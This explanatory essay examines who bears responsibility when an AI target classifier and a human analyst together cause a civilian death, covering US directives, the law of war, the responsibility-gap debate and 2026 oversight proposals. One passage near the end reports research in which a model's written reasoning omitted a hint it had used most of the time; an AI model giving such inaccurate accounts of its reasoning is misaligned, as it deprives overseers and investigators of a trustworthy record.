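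How early to field a system should depend on how quickly its users can discover a mistake and whether they can undo it. A unit can reasonably start using a document search tool or a maintenance forecast after modest tests and improve it as it goes. A classifier used for strike nominations can first run in the background while analysts work as before, so testers can compare its labels with the truth wherever someone later establishes it. Meanwhile, analysts can practise on recorded cases with known answers. The commander might then approve the classifier for open desert by day, where the evidence is strongest, and extend the approval to dusk only after the unit has repeated the tests in that light at the pace it expects to work.

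## Who is responsible when the operator and the system fail together

Suppose a commander approves the truck classifier for use in open desert by day. The classifier labels a farmer's truck "hostile", an analyst accepts the label, and an aircraft destroys the truck and kills the farmer. Whether the analyst was responsible depends on what "responsible" means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), and a four-sense version of his scheme fits this case.

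The analyst's task was to check the label, and the commander's was to decide where the unit would use the classifier. The analyst, the classifier, the engineer who set its threshold and the pilot all helped to cause the death. Legal liability depends on whether a court or a military authority has grounds to punish someone or order compensation. Moral blame depends on whether a person fell short of what others could fairly expect of them.

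A person can be responsible in one sense but not the others. A classifier can cause a death, but it cannot hold a duty or deserve blame. A state may owe the farmer's family compensation even if everyone involved was careful. A tester who hid bad results deserves blame even if, by luck, the classifier never makes the error he concealed.

### How the task of checking turns into blame

Under the unit's concept of employment, the analyst must validate every label, and the software records her name beside each acceptance. One wrong label among those she accepted does not show that she did her job badly, because no reviewer can catch every error. In the earlier example of twelve reviewers who catch half of the errors, planners could predict about four misses per reviewer per shift. Investigators who find the wrong label in the log after the strike may still blame her for it.

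Hindsight makes the mistake easier to make, because investigators already know what the truck was. Safety specialists guard against this with a "substitution test", in which they ask whether comparable people would have done the same. Investigators could mix the recorded case in with unrelated ones and give them to other trained analysts, using the same display and time limit.

A miss is stronger evidence that an analyst was careless when careful analysts rarely make it. Suppose 10 analysts in 100 are careless. With six minutes per case, careful analysts miss this kind of error 20% of the time and careless ones 80%. If all 100 review the truck, 18 careful analysts and 8 careless ones miss the error, so 31% of those who miss it are careless. With 20 seconds per case, careful analysts miss it 80% of the time and careless ones always do. Then 72 careful analysts and 10 careless ones miss it,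 so 12% of those who miss it are careless. Finding a miss in the log therefore gives investigators little more reason to suspect carelessness than the 10% rate they could have assumed beforehand.

### US policy on human judgment

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to the official summary from the Department of War (the administration's current name for the department), people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

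The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of judgment suits every case. A crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles cannot approve each interception, so some flexibility is sensible. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive's 2023 update kept the ambiguity of the 2012 original. An investigator cannot use the directive to determine whether 20 seconds was enough for the truck.

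The directive probably does not cover the truck classifier, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this exclusion leaves out decision support systems that recommend targets, and that it rests on the mistaken assumption that human judgment survives whenever a person makes the final choice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update to the definitions.

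The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated version appears to be public. The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable, though that clause concerns civil liberties and privacy, not mistaken strikes.

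The first of the department's February 2020 AI ethical principles makes personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, so it applies to engineers and testers as well as operators. A 2021 memorandum added six tenets for putting the principles into practice. Alissa Czyz directed the recent audit by GAO, Congress's audit agency. She points out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets were issued in a memo, not a department instruction.

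GAO treats the principles as still in force, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 changed what "responsible AI" involves. The department must now use models free from vendor usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. NSPM-11 adds that no company may be able to disable a system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Both measures give the department more control over where it uses a model and which version is in service, and make it harder for the department to blame the vendor for those choices.

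Allied standards use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The Political Declaration of 2023, apparently unchanged since, is more specific and commits states to training personnel in the limits of these systems. No court can enforce this commitment, but a state that made it and then put an untrained analyst on shift has a weak case for blaming her.

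### Duties under the law of war

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. As of late 2026, no change to the treaty has relaxed these duties for attacks that use AI.

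"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The analyst's review is part of how the commander verifies the target, so a commander who gives her 20 seconds when six minutes were practicable may have breached the duty even if the analyst did her best. It would be strange if a commander could reduce the duty by choosing a pace that leaves no time to check, unless the military situation demanded that pace. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so, and an analyst who cannot hold a nomination has neither.

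The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. An analyst who honestly believes an AI system's wrong label has therefore probably not committed a war crime, even if she was careless. Military law can still punish carelessness as dereliction of duty. After US forces struck the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but found no war crime, because the strike was unintentional. After a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody.

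Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits AI errors badly because a classifier is not a subordinate, and if an analyst's honest mistake is not a crime, the commander has no crime to prevent or punish. The commander's own duties to verify targets and take precautions are a better basis for accountability.

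A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. The Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party, makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. The UN mission's finding about the Minab school concerned state responsibility. But enforcement is weak because few courts can hear such claims.

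Developers have considerable legal protection in the United States. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Because of the warning requirement, an AI company could lose the defence if it knew its system was less reliable at identifying vehicles under canvas and hid this from the government.

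### Four views of who should answer

Soldiers often hold that the person who gives an order is responsible for it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, describes a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped, but he opposes letting a machine make the lethal decision.

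This view has practical advantages. A person who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to check it, and victims can demand an explanation from someone. But all of Ramos's sources agreed, so he can be answerable for the order without deserving blame for the mistake. Strict answerability also suits commanders better than analysts. The US Navy commonly removes a captain whose ship runs aground, even if he was asleep, because he trained the crew and organised the watch. The analyst didn't set the pace or the staffing, so the same rule would hold her responsible for other people's choices.

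Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the traditional idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. A learning machine acts on what it has learned from data, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict a particular action. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to fully autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it is unfair to hold programmers responsible for choices they could not foresee or commanders responsible for targets they did not choose, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Since he believes a just war requires someone to be accountable for each death, he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

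The best reply to Sparrow is that people can often foresee how frequently a system errs, even if they cannot foresee a particular error. Testers could know that the classifier mislabels five trucks in 100, even though nobody could know that it would mislabel this one. A commander who uses it for strikes accepts that risk and can be reckless to do so. A gap in responsibility remains when nobody could have anticipated the kind of failure, as with a shell that misfires for an unknown reason. Sparrow's argument also concerns weapons that choose their own targets, whereas a person reviews the classifier's label. His worry still applies if that person cannot judge the output, as with a forecast of an enemy's intentions.

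The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned that people will hold the wrong person responsible when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control.

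A civilian case illustrates both Elish's point and its limits. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators faulted Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers, but also found that the driver had been looking at her phone. Elish's concept describes where blame tends to fall, but it does not settle whether a particular operator deserves some of it.

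The military evidence for her pattern is mixed. Official reviews of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns did not single out the crews, and nobody lost rank over the Kabul strike. Operators' fear of being held responsible for everyone's mistakes is reasonable, but victims have at least as much reason to worry that nobody will be.

The fourth view divides responsibility among the people who design, test, command and operate the system. Marcus Schulzke defended it for autonomous weapons in a 2013 paper, arguing that commanders and developers share responsibility because they set the limits within which a machine acts. For the classifier, developers must disclose known weaknesses, testers must measure its limits, commanders must keep its use within those limits, and operators must check what they reasonably can. This view fits the past incidents best because most involved failures by several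 of these people.

Shared responsibility can end up belonging to no one, a danger the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) quotes Representative Don Bacon, who told a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon often has too little clarity about "who is responsible for what".

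Armed forces can reduce the problem by assigning duties to named people before they use a system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one individual in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. This would work if that person could slow the pace, demand another source or stop the strike. Without those powers, they would only be someone chosen in advance to take the blame. Naming one person should not excuse others either, because a commander who sets a reckless pace is no less to blame if a tester also hid bad results.

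### When it is fair to hold the operator responsible

Blaming the analyst for accepting the label makes sense only if she could have done something else. She needed to know that labels of this kind might be wrong, and she needed time to check. She also needed information from another source, because the blurred frame that misled the classifier would probably have misled her too. If she then had doubts, she needed the authority to refuse the label without being punished.

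The table applies these five conditions to two invented analysts. Both accept the same wrong label on a truck under canvas.

| Condition | Analyst G | Analyst H | Who answers if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate knowledge | Practised on recorded errors, including trucks under canvas | Heard only that the classifier is "95% accurate" | Trainers, or testers and developers who withheld its limits |
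| Time | Six minutes per case | 20 seconds per case | The commander who set the pace and staffing |
| Independent information | Radar tracks and a second drone | Only the frame that the classifier used | The programme office and the authors of the concept of employment |
| Authority to refuse | May hold any nomination | Needs the shift chief's consent | The commander |
| No penalty for refusing | Colleagues hold one nomination in ten without complaint | The chief reads out the names of slow reviewers | The commander and the shift chief |

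Analyst G did not open the radar track, which would have shown the truck leaving a farm. She had time to look and knew that canvas confused the classifier, so it is fair to blame her. Her superiors might discipline her for neglecting her duty, but she has probably not committed a war crime, because she believed the label.

Analyst H reviews 1,440 labels in an eight-hour shift. If the classifier really is 95% accurate, about 72 of them are wrong, and he has little means of telling which. Disciplining him would not improve the next analyst's chances. The last column lists the people who could have changed the result.

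The conditions are matters of degree and apply to each case rather than to the job as a whole. If children had been climbing on the truck in plain view, Analyst H would have needed no special training or radar track to see that something was wrong, and 20 seconds would have been enough time. Ignorance also does not excuse an analyst who skipped the training that would have prevented it.

Fear of a reprimand excuses less than the other missing conditions. Soldiers have a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order even if they would suffer for it, so Analyst H could not use the shift chief's disapproval as an excuse if he knew that the truck belonged to a farmer. The fear matters when he is unsure, because then even a small penalty can lead him to accept the label. He may also have a duty to report that he cannot check labels at this pace. If he reports it and nothing changes, the people who ignored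 him bear more of the blame for the next error.

### The dispute over human control in 2026

The Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without a public announcement, and Bloomberg obtained the text. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, the doctrine says that humans now initiate actions and envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

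On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members that holds hearings but does not write laws, heard testimony on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not ensure human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A log records that somebody pressed the approval button, so it would show the same click for Analysts G and H. Whether that person controlled the decision depends on whether she had time to intervene and whether others can later audit what happened.

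Five days later, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to examine AI's role in the Minab strike and the aborted boarding of the Chinese ship. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures. They relied on public reports, as most others outside the chain of command have had to do so far.

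GAO's audit of 14 October concerns the offices that should make sure operators get adequate training and tested systems. Besides the staff shortage described earlier, GAO found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026, four years after the plan appeared. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. The Pentagon agreed to issue a charter and address the staffing problem but, according to KJZZ, had done neither by 22 October.

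GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, four said their requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding. Ten projects out of 378 cannot represent the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a fielded system, its operators cannot reliably learn when it begins to fail in new ways, so they would lack the knowledge that makes it fair to blame them.

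In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the effects of imperfect alignment. That could be true of the war as a whole. If so, the department has chosen to accept more errors in exchange for speed, and it should answer for the errors that result.

### Records that could settle who did what

Investigators cannot apply the fairness conditions without records. They need the model version, the images it received, the score, the threshold and exactly what the analyst saw. They also need to know which other sources she opened, how long she spent, how many cases were waiting, whether she could have refused, and which test results and warnings her commander had received. Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had detailed tapes. Nothing comparable is public for Minab, so outsiders cannot reconstruct what Maven contributed to that strike, though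 the Pentagon may hold better records.

Whoever designs a system's log influences who gets blamed for a failure, and an incomplete log can lead to unfair blame. If the software records that Analyst H accepted a label at 14:03 but not that 200 more labels were waiting, the evidence will implicate him but not the people who set the pace.

Language models make it harder to reconstruct what happened because their answers can vary from day to day, so the unit has to store the original answer and its sources. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, says that bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from. She says AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

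Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the department to preserve the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This could help investigators find a mistaken step, but the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, a model that had used a hint to answer a question mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Investigators should therefore treat the written reasoning as a possibly inaccurate account and check it against the stored inputs.

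Congress has also had trouble finding out how the military uses AI. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that the leaders of the responsible House committee did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) have since proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

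### Proposals to write human involvement into law

Advocates of a statute argue that the present rules are too easy to change. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, states that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a Pentagon directive without Congress's approval. Congress has taken the smaller step of enacting a provision on notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Notification does not give lawmakers the power to block a waiver.

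The most detailed proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Systems would need ways for a person to intervene, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would collect failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to make the most of these technologies, and a separate section would have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills.

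Several of these requirements would help satisfy the fairness conditions. Monitoring data would improve what operators know, and a means of intervening would give them some power to refuse. Near-miss records would be especially useful because trainers could teach from errors that harmed nobody. Liang mentions no minimum time per decision, limit on workload or protection for people who refuse. If the final law also omitted these, "ultimate human responsibility" could fall on Analyst H. Liang described the Senate text's path through Congress as uncertain, and the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

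In July, three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Because of the "or", a 20-second approval might be enough to meet the requirement.

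The bill's other main requirement is stronger. Commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, which would give analysts the independent information that Analyst H lacked. The requirement would also be hard to meet, because AI already processes much of the imagery and many of the intercepts that analysts use. A second source might look independent but be based on another model's output, so the unit would need to trace where each report came from before counting it as verification.
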